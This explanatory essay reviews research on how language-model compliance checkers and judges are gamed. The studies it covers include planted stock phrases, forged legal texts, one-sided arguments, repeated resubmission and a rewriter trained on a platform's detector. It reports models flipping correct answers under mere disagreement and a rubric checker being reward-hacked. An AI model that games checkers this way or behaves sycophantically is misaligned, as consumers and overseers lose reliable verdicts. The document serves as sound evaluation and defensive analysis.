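The most direct test used adverts much like the lending platform's. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) introduced Principle-Bench, a set of 168 invented promotions for crypto-assets. Each promotion is paired with an FCA standard it has to meet, either the requirement to be fair, clear and not misleading or the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly members of the public.

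GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, wrote the promotions. Sarkar gave it a summary of public FCA material, told it whether each promotion should comply, and used that instruction as the ground truth. The set has 100 original promotions, 30 reworded ones, 10 borderline ones, and 28 that test gaming. For those 28, the model inserted at least three stock phrases that pointed to the wrong verdict but left the substance alone, so the right verdict should not have changed. For example, a promotion that was unsuitable for its audience might gain the sentence "Client can absorb a total loss".

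GPT-OSS 120B was also the main judge. Its prompt contained the standard, a list of example phrases for and against compliance, and the promotion.

| Standard | Accuracy on original promotions | Accuracy with phrases added |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, clear and not misleading | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Consumer Duty | 0.74 | 0.27 |

On the Consumer Duty, the judge did much worse than a coin toss once the phrases were added. Sarkar calls this "compliance theatre", where a firm recites the right words without changing what it does.

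Sarkar describes the failure as the judge passing non-compliant promotions. If all the altered Consumer Duty promotions were non-compliant, the judge approved 73% of them. The 0.27 isn't strictly a false approval rate, though, because the method also allows for damaging phrases in a lawful promotion.

Simpler tools failed in other ways. A program that counted keywords misjudged every altered promotion on the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard. Three programs that compare texts by overall similarity in meaning scored 0.67 on the altered Consumer Duty promotions, well above the language model, because they could not treat the added phrases as evidence. But they scored only 0.50 on the original promotions, which is too low to be useful.

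### Why one standard held and the other did not

Sarkar attributes the difference to the kind of phrase. The Consumer Duty phrases were short factual statements about the customer or the product, while those for the other standard were general praise, such as "presents a fair picture". The judge gave this praise little weight.

This makes sense, because the judge has the whole promotion, and that is most of what it needs to decide whether the promotion is fair and clear. Whether customers get good outcomes depends on who they are, what they can afford and what the firm does for them later. The judge can't see any of this, so a sentence that supplies the missing fact strongly influences its verdict.

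Sarkar did not test this explanation by swapping the two kinds of phrase. The Consumer Duty was also harder for the judge before anyone added phrases, so its verdicts there may simply have been easier to change.

The set-up also made the judge easier to game, because the added phrases came from the same list of examples that the judge had in its prompt. A real submitter would usually have to guess those examples, although the FCA's published guidance would make guessing fairly easy. Submitters can also easily get help with the writing, since GPT-OSS 120B refused only 2 of Sarkar's 30 requests to add misleading phrases.

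### How much weight the result can bear

The gaming test has only 28 cases. Its scores are consistent with 4 right answers out of 15 on the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 on the other standard. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52% on the Consumer Duty and from 67% to 99% on the other standard. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the standards is probably real, but the size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain.

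Sarkar was also the only person who checked the labels. He wrote the marking criteria and published them before scoring anything, so he couldn't have adjusted them to suit the results. He could still have misread the Consumer Duty, and FCA staff might have disagreed with his reading.

The same model also wrote the promotions and judged them, so it may have been more easily swayed by its own prose. Sarkar therefore ran a second judge, Kimi K2.6, from a different developer. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49 on the original Consumer Duty promotions but only 0.16, close to chance, on the altered ones. He takes the drop as confirmation that the fault lies in the model rather than the promotions.

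That conclusion goes beyond the figures, because he reports only how often Kimi agreed with GPT-OSS 120B, not how often Kimi was right. There are only two possible verdicts, so one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. If the same phrases had misled Kimi in the same promotions, the two would have agreed closely. A kappa near zero could mean that Kimi was right most of the time, or that it made just as many mistakes on different promotions. So Principle-Bench shows that visible phrases can badly mislead one judge on one standard, but not how common this weakness is.

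### False facts and contradicted phrases

The assurances "client can absorb a total loss" and "presents a fair picture" can mislead a checker in different ways. The first is a factual claim about the client that neither a model nor a human reviewer could verify from the promotion alone. The second is a judgment of the promotion itself, which any reader can check against the rest of the text. If the next line promises guaranteed returns, it contradicts that judgment, and a checker that still accepts the judgment has misread the promotion.

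Better models can fix bad reading, but they still can't check the lending platform's claim about its loans without access to the loan book.

Principle-Bench counts a wrong verdict as the same error whether the judge misread the promotion or accepted a claim it couldn't check. Its labels treat the right verdict as unchanged when "Client can absorb a total loss" is added. This is correct if the sentence is false or the promotion breaks the standard for some other reason. Otherwise, the judge may have drawn a fair conclusion from the text. Giving the same 28 promotions to experienced compliance staff would help separate the two kinds of mistake. Phrases that also misled the staff would probably be claims no reader could check, while phrases that misled only the model would suggest that it read them badly.

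There is also some evidence elsewhere that models miss flaws in what they read. GPT-5 gave a Saudi shop partial credit for privacy headings with no text under them. In *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), models played US Supreme Court justices questioning a lawyer. Most models noticed logical fallacies over 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories tested. But when the lawyer switched to arguing the opponent's side halfway through, they challenged it less than 10% of the time. Their task was to ask a realistic next question, not to judge the argument, so some may have noticed the switch without challenging it. A checker told to look for contradictions would probably catch more.

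However, a judge may notice a conflict without reflecting it in the verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges could answer that the evidence pointed neither way, but they chose that answer too rarely. Some judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before answering. When these judges wrongly chose one side, they had usually listed evidence for the other.

This matters even more for facts that nobody can check from the submission alone. The lending platform's checker must return "approve" or "reject", so it can't report that the answer depends on the loan book. A third option would be easy to add but may not be enough, since the judges in *Cherry-pick Override* already had one.

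Models may also accept a party's account too readily. *DLawBench* (2026) had models act as a lawyer consulting with a client. The models tended to start from the client's unverified story and build legal support on it. This is weaker evidence about a checker, because a lawyer is supposed to be on the client's side and a checker has no client. But a checker would make the same mistake if it treated the platform's claim about its loans as settled and then correctly applied the law to it.

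A checker told to ignore every unsupported claim would reject many lawful submissions. Honest firms also state that their customers can bear a loss, and under a standard like the Consumer Duty, such facts may be what makes a promotion lawful.

### Citations to law that has changed

A submitter can also make claims about the law. The operator normally supplies the main rule, but the lending platform might quote an exemption from another regulation. The checker may not have the original text to compare it with.

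Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models answer legal questions when the legal text they are given is wrong. They had a model write 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions about pairs of EU legal acts, where one act repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. Seven models answered the questions without any legal text, then with the true text of both acts, and then with an altered text that pointed to a wrong answer without stating it.

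One question concerns a fishing regulation from 1983. The correct answer is that it governed catches of saithe, while an older regulation still governed herring. The altered version added "UNIFORM" to the title, inserted a clause covering all fishing voyages, and moved the herring provisions elsewhere. Someone reading only that version would reasonably conclude that the new regulation covered both fish.

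The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models.

| Model | No text | True text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the altered texts steered them towards the wrong answer. GPT-OSS 120B got 62.6% of the questions right with no text and 13.4% right with the altered one, so it must have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on at least 49% of them. Altering part of the text was enough to cause most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B scored about 36% when only a fifth of the text was altered.

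*Sycophants in the Courtroom* calls this *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with what a user or source presents instead of judging it independently. That seems a little harsh, because an accurate reading of a false text leads to a false answer. A human lawyer with the same pages and nothing else to consult would often make the same mistake, though no human took the test for comparison. But the prompt warned the models to look out for misleading details, as the paper's appendix shows, and the models often had the right answer before they saw the text.

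Molfetta and colleagues also argue that models are more fragile in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more easily misled, but their figures only partly support these claims. With altered medical texts, GPT-OSS 120B kept 54.8% of answers right, far more than in law. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 18.8%, and all four of the smallest models did worse in medicine than in law. The 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS did almost equally badly on the altered legal texts. The GPT-OSS models ran at low reasoning effort, and Gemini had a similar limit. Stronger models with more time to think might notice more inconsistencies, but they still couldn't detect a careful forgery without looking up the original.

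Looking up the original can also mislead models if the records have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) asked models whether a cited document was still in force. With a publisher's complete record of which documents had replaced others, the models did nearly as well as a simple database lookup. When the researchers removed some of the entries, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention any doubt. This happened even when the record stated, truthfully, that it contained no replacement for the document. When the record was labelled unverified or incomplete, three of the four models returned most of the way to their performance from the texts alone, including its false alarms.

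The record in that study came from a publisher, not an interested party. A submitter could produce a similar record by attaching the results of a search that found no later version of the exemption. If the same effect occurs here, the attachment would make the checker less likely to notice signs in the text that the exemption had expired.

### Better arguments and better advocates

Even when a submitter states the facts and the law honestly, one argument may persuade a model where another fails. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this with 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, five from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland.

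GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. Suttle and Lillis then showed 20 judge set-ups the facts and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. Because they drew the arguments at random, each advocate should have had the stronger side about as often as the weaker one. A judge unaffected by the arguments would therefore choose each advocate about half the time.

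For a pair of advocates, *persuadability* is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. The lower figures somewhat overstate the effect because the formula counts any lead as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score around 0.04 on average. In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

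The next table shows results for seven of the judges in trials where advocates received the facts but not the arguments from the real case. The last column shows how often the winner changed when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides. For that test, they used Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had withdrawn the earlier version.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins: average pair (%) | Most uneven pair (%) | Winner changes with order (%) |
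|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 60 | 73 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, longer thinking | 61 | 67 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 61 | 72 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69 | 90 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 70 | 82 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 63 | 76 | 23 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal effort | 59 | 63 | 58 |

GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 58% of cases when the two sides swapped places, although it appears to be the least persuadable judge in the table. Its low persuadability seems to result mainly from a failure to distinguish good arguments from bad ones. A buyer who chose a checker for low persuadability alone could get one whose decisions are close to random.

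### Why a checker should be open to some persuasion

A model acting as a judge should be open to persuasion. In the spacecraft test, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly refused a veteran whose 1,000 flight hours met the requirement. If the applicant had pointed to the veterans' exemption, a good checker would have changed its verdict. Suttle says in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* that there would be no point in letting the parties argue if the judge could not be persuaded. But the decision should rest on the law and the facts, not on the advocate's skill.

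Suttle and Lillis chose cases with no agreed right answer, so their results can't show whether the better argument led to a better decision. They also don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. They did test whether the models were responding to legal content or to style. In eight contests, an advocate argued against a copy of itself that had seen the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight, by margins that ranged from tiny to fairly large, so legal content had some influence.

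Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judging models did, but neither put GPT-4o last, which the judging models consistently did. The judging models may have responded to something that trained readers do not value. All four Qwen set-ups also favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, while both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups favoured the one who made fewer. A submitter who knew which model was judging could adjust the length of a covering letter to suit it.

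Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* suggests a way to tell whether a model is properly responding to relevant facts or being unduly influenced by the user's wishes. The tester first changes only which answer the user wants, and the model's answer should stay the same. The tester then changes a legally relevant fact, and the answer should change.

Suttle also worries that persuadable judges favour people who can afford the best advocates. Cost may be less of a barrier in compliance checks, because the strongest advocate in the experiment was GPT-5.1, which is sold to the public. The advantage would go to submitters who think to use such a model, whether or not their content is lawful.

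### When nobody argues the other side

A compliance submission normally contains only one side of the argument. The lending platform explains why its advert is lawful, and no lawyer for the future lenders replies. Suttle and Lillis also tested this situation. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the losing side. In one version, the judge saw only the case and the argument. In the other, it also saw its own earlier decision, as it would in a continuing conversation.

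| Judge | Changed its decision: fresh case (%) | After seeing its earlier decision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 11 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer thinking | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 17 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29 | 88 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal effort | 82 | 77 |

The fresh case is closest to a first submission, and its results varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7% of cases when given an argument, but this may be only its normal inconsistency, since it gave its usual answer just 92% of the time without one. Qwen3-32B gave its usual answer 94% of the time without an argument and changed it 93% of the time with one. GPT-5-nano, which had seemed hard to persuade, changed its answer in 82% of cases when given only one side's argument.

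These were hard cases, chosen because competent judges had disagreed, so a changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake. The models should be steadier on clear cases. But every judge received the same neutral summary of the facts, and the advocates had to stick to it, whereas the lending platform writes both the argument and the facts. The good results for the largest commercial models therefore show that they can resist one-sided legal argument, but not that they would catch the false claim that every loan is secured by property.

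### Repeated disagreement

Some checkers let submitters reply, for instance by appealing a rejection or asking follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision five times as often when it could see its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis suggest that training models to be helpful inclines them to agree with a user who challenges their answer, but when two advocates argue opposite sides, there is no single user to agree with.

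*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested this kind of pressure on 180 questions, mostly about US law, including bar-exam questions, contract clauses and tasks from LegalBench. After a model answered, the researchers challenged its answer without giving a sound legal reason. In some challenges they claimed the authority of a lawyer, and in others they simply disagreed.

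Across 6,305 exchanges, the models abandoned an initially correct answer 62.1% of the time. Unlike the changes in the split appeals, these were all for the worse. On questions with four options, the models adopted the wrong answer the researchers had planted 49.6% of the time. Even if they had abandoned every correct answer and picked at random among the other three options, they would have chosen the planted one only a third of the time, so the pushback also steered them toward that answer.

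Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this weakness. All the models answered between 60.0% and 68.9% of the questions correctly at first, but their scores on the study's index of sycophancy ranged from 0.17 to 0.78. Resistance to claims of authority did not reveal it either. The model that best withstood people claiming to be lawyers still changed its answer on 70.7% of questions when someone merely disagreed. A model that ranked second-safest on a standard test of resistance to authority kept its correct answer through a whole series of challenges on fewer than 7% of questions.

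An operator who had tested a checker only with claims of authority, such as "as a qualified solicitor", could think it was safe when a plain "I don't agree" would defeat it. Challenges that cite sources may be even more effective. In *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which covered mathematics and medicine, rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right answers to wrong ones.

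This matters for appeals but not for first attempts, since most submissions get a verdict in a single pass. An operator could send each appeal to the model as a new case, without the earlier verdict or the conversation that followed it. Judging by the figures from Suttle and Lillis, that would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much harder to sway and GPT-5.1 slightly easier, so the operator would have to test the change on the model it uses.

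## What happens when submitters revise drafts against the checker?

A submitter who can see the checker's verdicts doesn't have to understand how it works to get past it. Suppose the lending platform, half of whose loans aren't secured by property, asks a language model for 20 versions of its false advert and runs them all through the checker. The checker correctly rejects 19 but wrongly passes one, and the platform publishes that one.

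Submitters discard the drafts that the checker correctly refuses, so its errors are over-represented among the adverts it approves. This *selection* can happen without anyone intending it. A marketing team that keeps editing a refused advert until it passes will get the same result if the edits never change the false claim.

### What 20 attempts are worth

If each draft of an unlawful advert has a chance *q* of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts passes is

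1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each draft has a 5% chance of approval, a submitter who tries 20 drafts has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The approval rate for single drafts therefore understates how often persistent submitters pass.

Drafts of the same advert are not independent, because some adverts state their breach so plainly that no rewording hides it. Suppose 40% of unlawful adverts can never pass, while the average chance of approval per draft is still 5%. The other 60% must then have about an 8.3% chance per draft, and the overall chance of approval within 20 drafts is 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.083)²⁰], or about 49%, compared with about 64% if drafts were independent. An operator who had measured only the 5% average could not tell which figure applied.

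Repeated tries can help much less when some problems are far harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B, a small model that solves problems from a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

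Checkers also tend to make mistakes on the same items. Iyengar reports that on another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. In the spacecraft test, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its seven wrong refusals in all 70 trials. So a firm gains little by persisting with an advert that the checker reliably catches. But a false wording that has passed once will probably pass again, for that firm and any competitor that copies it.

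The 64% is not an upper limit either, because it applies to a submitter who learns nothing between drafts. If the submitter learned enough from each refusal to raise the next draft's chance of passing by one percentage point, ten drafts would be about as likely to produce a pass as 20 drafts written without learning.

### Approvals that took several attempts

Selection also makes some approvals much less reliable than others. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 submissions are unlawful, and the checker approves 10% of unlawful drafts and rejects 5% of lawful ones. Suppose everyone whose draft is rejected writes another, and the checker's error rates stay the same each time.

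| Attempt | Lawful submissions approved | Unlawful submissions approved | Share of these approvals that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,025 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Second | 451 | 45 | 9% |
| Third | 23 | 41 | 64% |
| Fourth | 1 | 36 | 97% |

Most lawful submissions pass on the first try, so most submitters still trying after two refusals have unlawful content. After four rounds, the checker has approved 172 of the 500 unlawful submissions. A real checker would probably refuse some lawful submissions repeatedly, as Opus 4.6 did with the veteran, so the later rows would be less extreme.

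In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in mathematics. They had a model write up to eight solutions to each problem, and a simple program passed any solution whose final answer matched the expected one. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to pass. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 passing solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

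| Attempts needed | Passing solutions that people judged wrong | That one model judged wrong | That another model judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The writing model received no feedback between attempts, so selection alone produced the rise in the share of wrong solutions. The percentages won't carry over to adverts, because a mathematical solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and adverts have no exact equivalent. The two judging models' judgments showed the same trend as the mathematicians', but the share of wrong solutions was roughly half the mathematicians' figure according to one model and roughly a quarter according to the other. An operator who used a second model to audit late approvals could therefore badly underestimate how many were wrong.

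In some fields, retrying stops being worthwhile at some point, but a dishonest submitter has no such limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied models that rewrite code until it passes a set of tests. After counting the harm from faulty code that passes, it found that the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. That calculation assumes that whoever keeps trying is harmed by a wrong pass, as a programmer is. A dishonest lender profits from a wrong pass, so it has no reason to stop until the operator imposes a limit.

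### Goodhart's law and the cost of a change

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a test for accepting or refusing people. Contestant sees the test and can change what Jury will see, but doing so takes money or effort.

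In symbols, a Contestant who starts at *x* moves to whichever *y* gives the highest value of

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*y*) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, and *c* is the cost of moving from *x* to *y*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so Contestant moves only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants the final verdicts to match what Contestant deserved at the start.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a pupil's home predicts success at school, but if a school selected on it, parents could buy books that nobody reads. As an invented example, suppose a place is worth £500 to a family, a book costs £10, and the school wants families that already own 100 books. If it requires 100 books, a family with 51 can buy 49 more for £490 and get in.

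The school can anticipate this and set the bar at 149. A family with 99 books would then have to spend the full £500 to get in, so it gains nothing by trying, while a family with 100 can still get in for £490. The school now accepts exactly the families it wanted, but many of them have to spend money to get in even though they already deserved a place. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the average cost to people who deserve acceptance the *social burden*.

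This remedy works only if changes are difficult to make. With a language model, the lending platform can easily reword its advert, whether or not its loans are secured by property. A stricter test of tone would make every firm write more carefully without separating honest firms from dishonest ones.

A checker is harder to game when its verdict depends on the claims that bring in business, because submitters lose money by dropping them. In an experiment on spam, Hardt and colleagues took into account that a spammer loses money by removing a link to malicious software, since the link is the purpose of the message. Similarly, the platform loses lenders if it has to drop "Every loan secured on UK property" to pass the checker.

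Keeping the test secret gives only partial protection. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a secret test from its verdicts, and a submitter who redrafts after each refusal is working it out in this way.

### An advert rewriter trained on a platform's detector

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent have trained a model to do this redrafting. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) say in *R³* that online platforms reject millions of adverts a day and that advertisers often struggle with the complicated rules. The model rewrites the offending sentences in a video advert's speech and on-screen text, then re-records the speech in a copy of the speaker's voice. It has a legitimate purpose, which is to help advertisers fix rejected adverts without losing their message. Platforms also earn more when more adverts pass.

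The system covers four kinds of claim:

- specific figures, such as a course that has helped 5,000 students pass an exam
- absolute claims, such as a cosmetic that every woman needs
- superlatives, such as "No.1"
- misleading exaggeration, such as a cream that instantly makes people look 20 years younger

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on about 11,000 samples from a real moderation system. They first trained it to imitate rewrites by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini's first attempt at rewriting an advert failed, a program compared failed and successful rewrites of that advert, had a model explain what made the difference, and used the explanation in later attempts.

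The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that earn a higher score, or reward. The reward had four parts:

- Format (*F*) checks that the output has the right structure and quotes the original sentences exactly.
- Compliance (*C*) is 1 if the platform's own violation detector passes the rewritten advert, and 0 if not.
- Minimal editing (*E*) gives full marks for changing up to a set number of sentences, and fewer marks beyond that. Seven worked best.
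- Coherence (*K*) is a language model's judgment of whether the changed sentences read well and keep the advertiser's meaning.

In the final stage of training, the total was

*R* = 0.1*F* + 5*C* + *C*(0.4*E* + 0.5*K*).

The reward was at most 6 for a rewrite that satisfied the detector and at most 0.1 for one that didn't. No part of it measured whether the advert was true. The coherence judge gave full marks to a rewrite that kept the core marketing message, even if that message was false, and only swapped banned terms for permitted synonyms.

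The table shows results on about 1,000 other adverts. The rows from "compliance reward" onwards add one element at a time, which shows what each contributes.

| Model | Compliant (%) | Sentences changed per advert | Coherent (%) | Compliant and coherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 50.3 | 8.2 | 45.1 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.1 | 6.2 | 98.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation | 82.6 | 7.7 | 87.5 | 72.2 |
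| With compliance reward | 89.9 | 11.3 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| With minimal-edit reward too | 83.4 | 6.3 | 88.0 | 73.4 |
| With coherence reward too | 83.1 | 6.6 | 92.8 | 77.2 |
| R³: same rewards, in two stages | 85.5 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 81.0 |

When rewarded only for compliance, the model passed most often but rewrote more than 11 sentences per advert. Rewarding it for small edits cut the pass rate by more than six points. R³ recovered some of that loss by learning to pass first and to edit lightly afterwards. The reward for light editing is as useful to a dishonest advertiser trying to get an advert through as to an honest one trying to make it lawful, because both want the smallest change that works.

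R³ did best on superlatives, where measured compliance reached 98.9%, and worst on misleading exaggeration, where it rose from 31.1% to 76.2%. Deleting a superlative such as "No.1" is close to following a rule, but toning down an exaggeration means meeting a standard, which takes judgment to apply.

Chen and colleagues don't say who or what measured compliance in these tests, and they report no check by a human moderator or a lawyer. The most likely judge is the detector that supplied the training reward. If so, 85.5% is the share of rewritten adverts that passed the same detector the model was trained to pass.

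Some of those adverts must have improved, since removing a claim to be "No.1" removes that fault. But R³ might also change "helped 5,000 students pass" to "helped many students pass". The new version is just as false as the old one if the course helped nobody. If the course did help 5,000 students and the advertiser can prove it, the original may already have been lawful, although the platform's rules forbade it. All of these cases count as successes in the published figures.

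In a three-day trial on a live advertising platform, R³'s measured compliance was 86.5%, against 83.9% for the model trained only by imitation, and advertisers adopted R³'s rewrites 21% more often. These results don't settle the matter. The higher adoption rate shows that advertisers liked the rewrites, but they would also like rewrites that preserved a profitable false claim.

### A similar experiment with independent judges

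Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did use independent judges in a study outside advertising, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. During training, a checker compared each answer with a list of criteria and rewarded the model for every criterion the answer seemed to meet. Three leading models from different companies judged the same answers, but their verdicts did not affect the training.

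At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the checker's newly credited criteria all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the wrongly credited share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the judges on 83% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS 120B on 92%. But GPT-4o-mini ended up giving about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS 120B, because training reinforced answers that exploited its mistakes. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini got worse in the second half of training, while GPT-4o-mini kept giving it higher scores.

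Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic. An advert that mentions risk without giving the required warning could pass because of any of these mistakes.

The judges were also models and may have shared some blind spots with the checkers. A credit counted as wrong only if all three judges rejected it, so the true rates of wrong credits are probably higher. R³ could be closer to the weak case or the strong one, depending on how accurate the platform's detector is. Chen and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

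### Text tuned on one model and read by another

R³ had access to the detector itself, but an outside submitter may have to practise on other models and hope that the results carry over. The best evidence on this comes from online shopping, where sellers want AI assistants to rank their products highly. In *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025), models ranked ten Amazon listings for a shopper's request, before and after one listing was rewritten.

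The researchers had a model revise 15 sets of rewriting instructions using feedback from four ranking models. They then tested the revised sets on five ranking models, two of which, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given no feedback. The improvements carried over to these two models, where the revised instructions beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Sellers benefited much less than that suggests, because many of the original instructions had made listings worse. Compared with leaving the listing alone, only 4 of the 15 improved sets raised its average rank with GPT-5, and only 5 with Claude. The largest average gains were 0.11 and 0.40 of a place out of ten. A compliance checker gives a verdict instead of a ranking, so these results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that practising on substitutes is much less effective than practising on the checker itself.

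Bagga and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They included a clause in the ranking models' instructions telling the models to rank listings with misleading or manipulative claims lower and to report them. They tried 14 types of manipulative rewriting on five models.

| Type of rewriting | GPT-5: reported (%) | GPT-5: places gained | Llama 4 Maverick: reported (%) | Llama 4 Maverick: places gained |
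|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme superlatives | 100 | −4.1 | 100 | −2.3 |
| Invented reviews | 99 | −3.8 | 76 | +1.6 |
| Invented statistics | 98 | −3.3 | 60 | +1.8 |
| Imitating a style that models favour | 10 | +0.4 | 15 | +1.0 |

The warning clause worked well against crude manipulation when GPT-5 or Claude read the listings. Llama 4 Maverick flagged most listings with invented statistics but still ranked them higher on average. So a warning clause may give staff a useful list of suspect listings without protecting the ranking.

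In a further test, Bagga and colleagues told a model to find rewriting instructions that raised a listing's rank without triggering a report. The model started from four styles, three of them manipulative. On average, the share of listings reported fell by 60 percentage points and the listings' rank rose by 2.2 places. The final instructions called for neutral, factual text, and the researchers conclude that the gains came from better content rather than manipulation.

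That may be true, but successful manipulation would also produce a low report rate. Three volunteers compared 100 rewritten listings with the originals and scored their faithfulness at 91 out of 100, but the rewrites came from an earlier experiment in which nobody had asked the model to avoid detection. The volunteers also compared only the texts, so they couldn't tell whether the original descriptions were true of the products.

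### Redrafts that fix the fault

Much redrafting is what the law intends, as when a homeowner moves a wall that Austin's Pre-Check flagged as too close to the boundary. In Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury's verdicts are scored against Contestant's position before any changes, so even a genuine improvement would count as gaming. Later work, such as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), allows a change to both raise someone's score and make them better qualified.

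Other submitters redraft because the checker wrongly rejected a lawful submission. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of people who have to reword inoffensive posts that a filter wrongly blocked. In the example of 10,000 submissions, second attempts let through 451 lawful submissions and 45 unlawful ones.

Some evidence suggests that feedback from a model brings real improvement. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), software repeatedly revised 30 scientific papers in response to an AI reviewer. The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best version of each paper. A second AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, also scored successive versions higher, which makes it less likely that the software had merely learned the first reviewer's quirks. The researchers take this as proof of genuine gains,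 but two AI reviewers can share a weakness, and picking each paper's highest-scoring version inflates the gain, just as selecting a passing advert does.

Some compliance tools already redraft texts. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system for Canadian and Quebec law that scores a text and, if the score is too low, has a model rewrite it using the explanation for the score. The system makes up to three rewrites and sends any case that needs the third to a person. This saves staff time, but a text that passes after one or two rewrites skips human review, even though it is more likely to have passed by mistake than one that passed at once.

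To tell correction from gaming, an operator needs to know how revision changed both the checker's verdict and the submission's true legal status. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) similarly compares how much people's scores and their true qualifications change when they follow a language model's advice. For a compliance checker, experts would judge the legal status of the first and last drafts of the same submission without knowing which was which or what the checker had decided.

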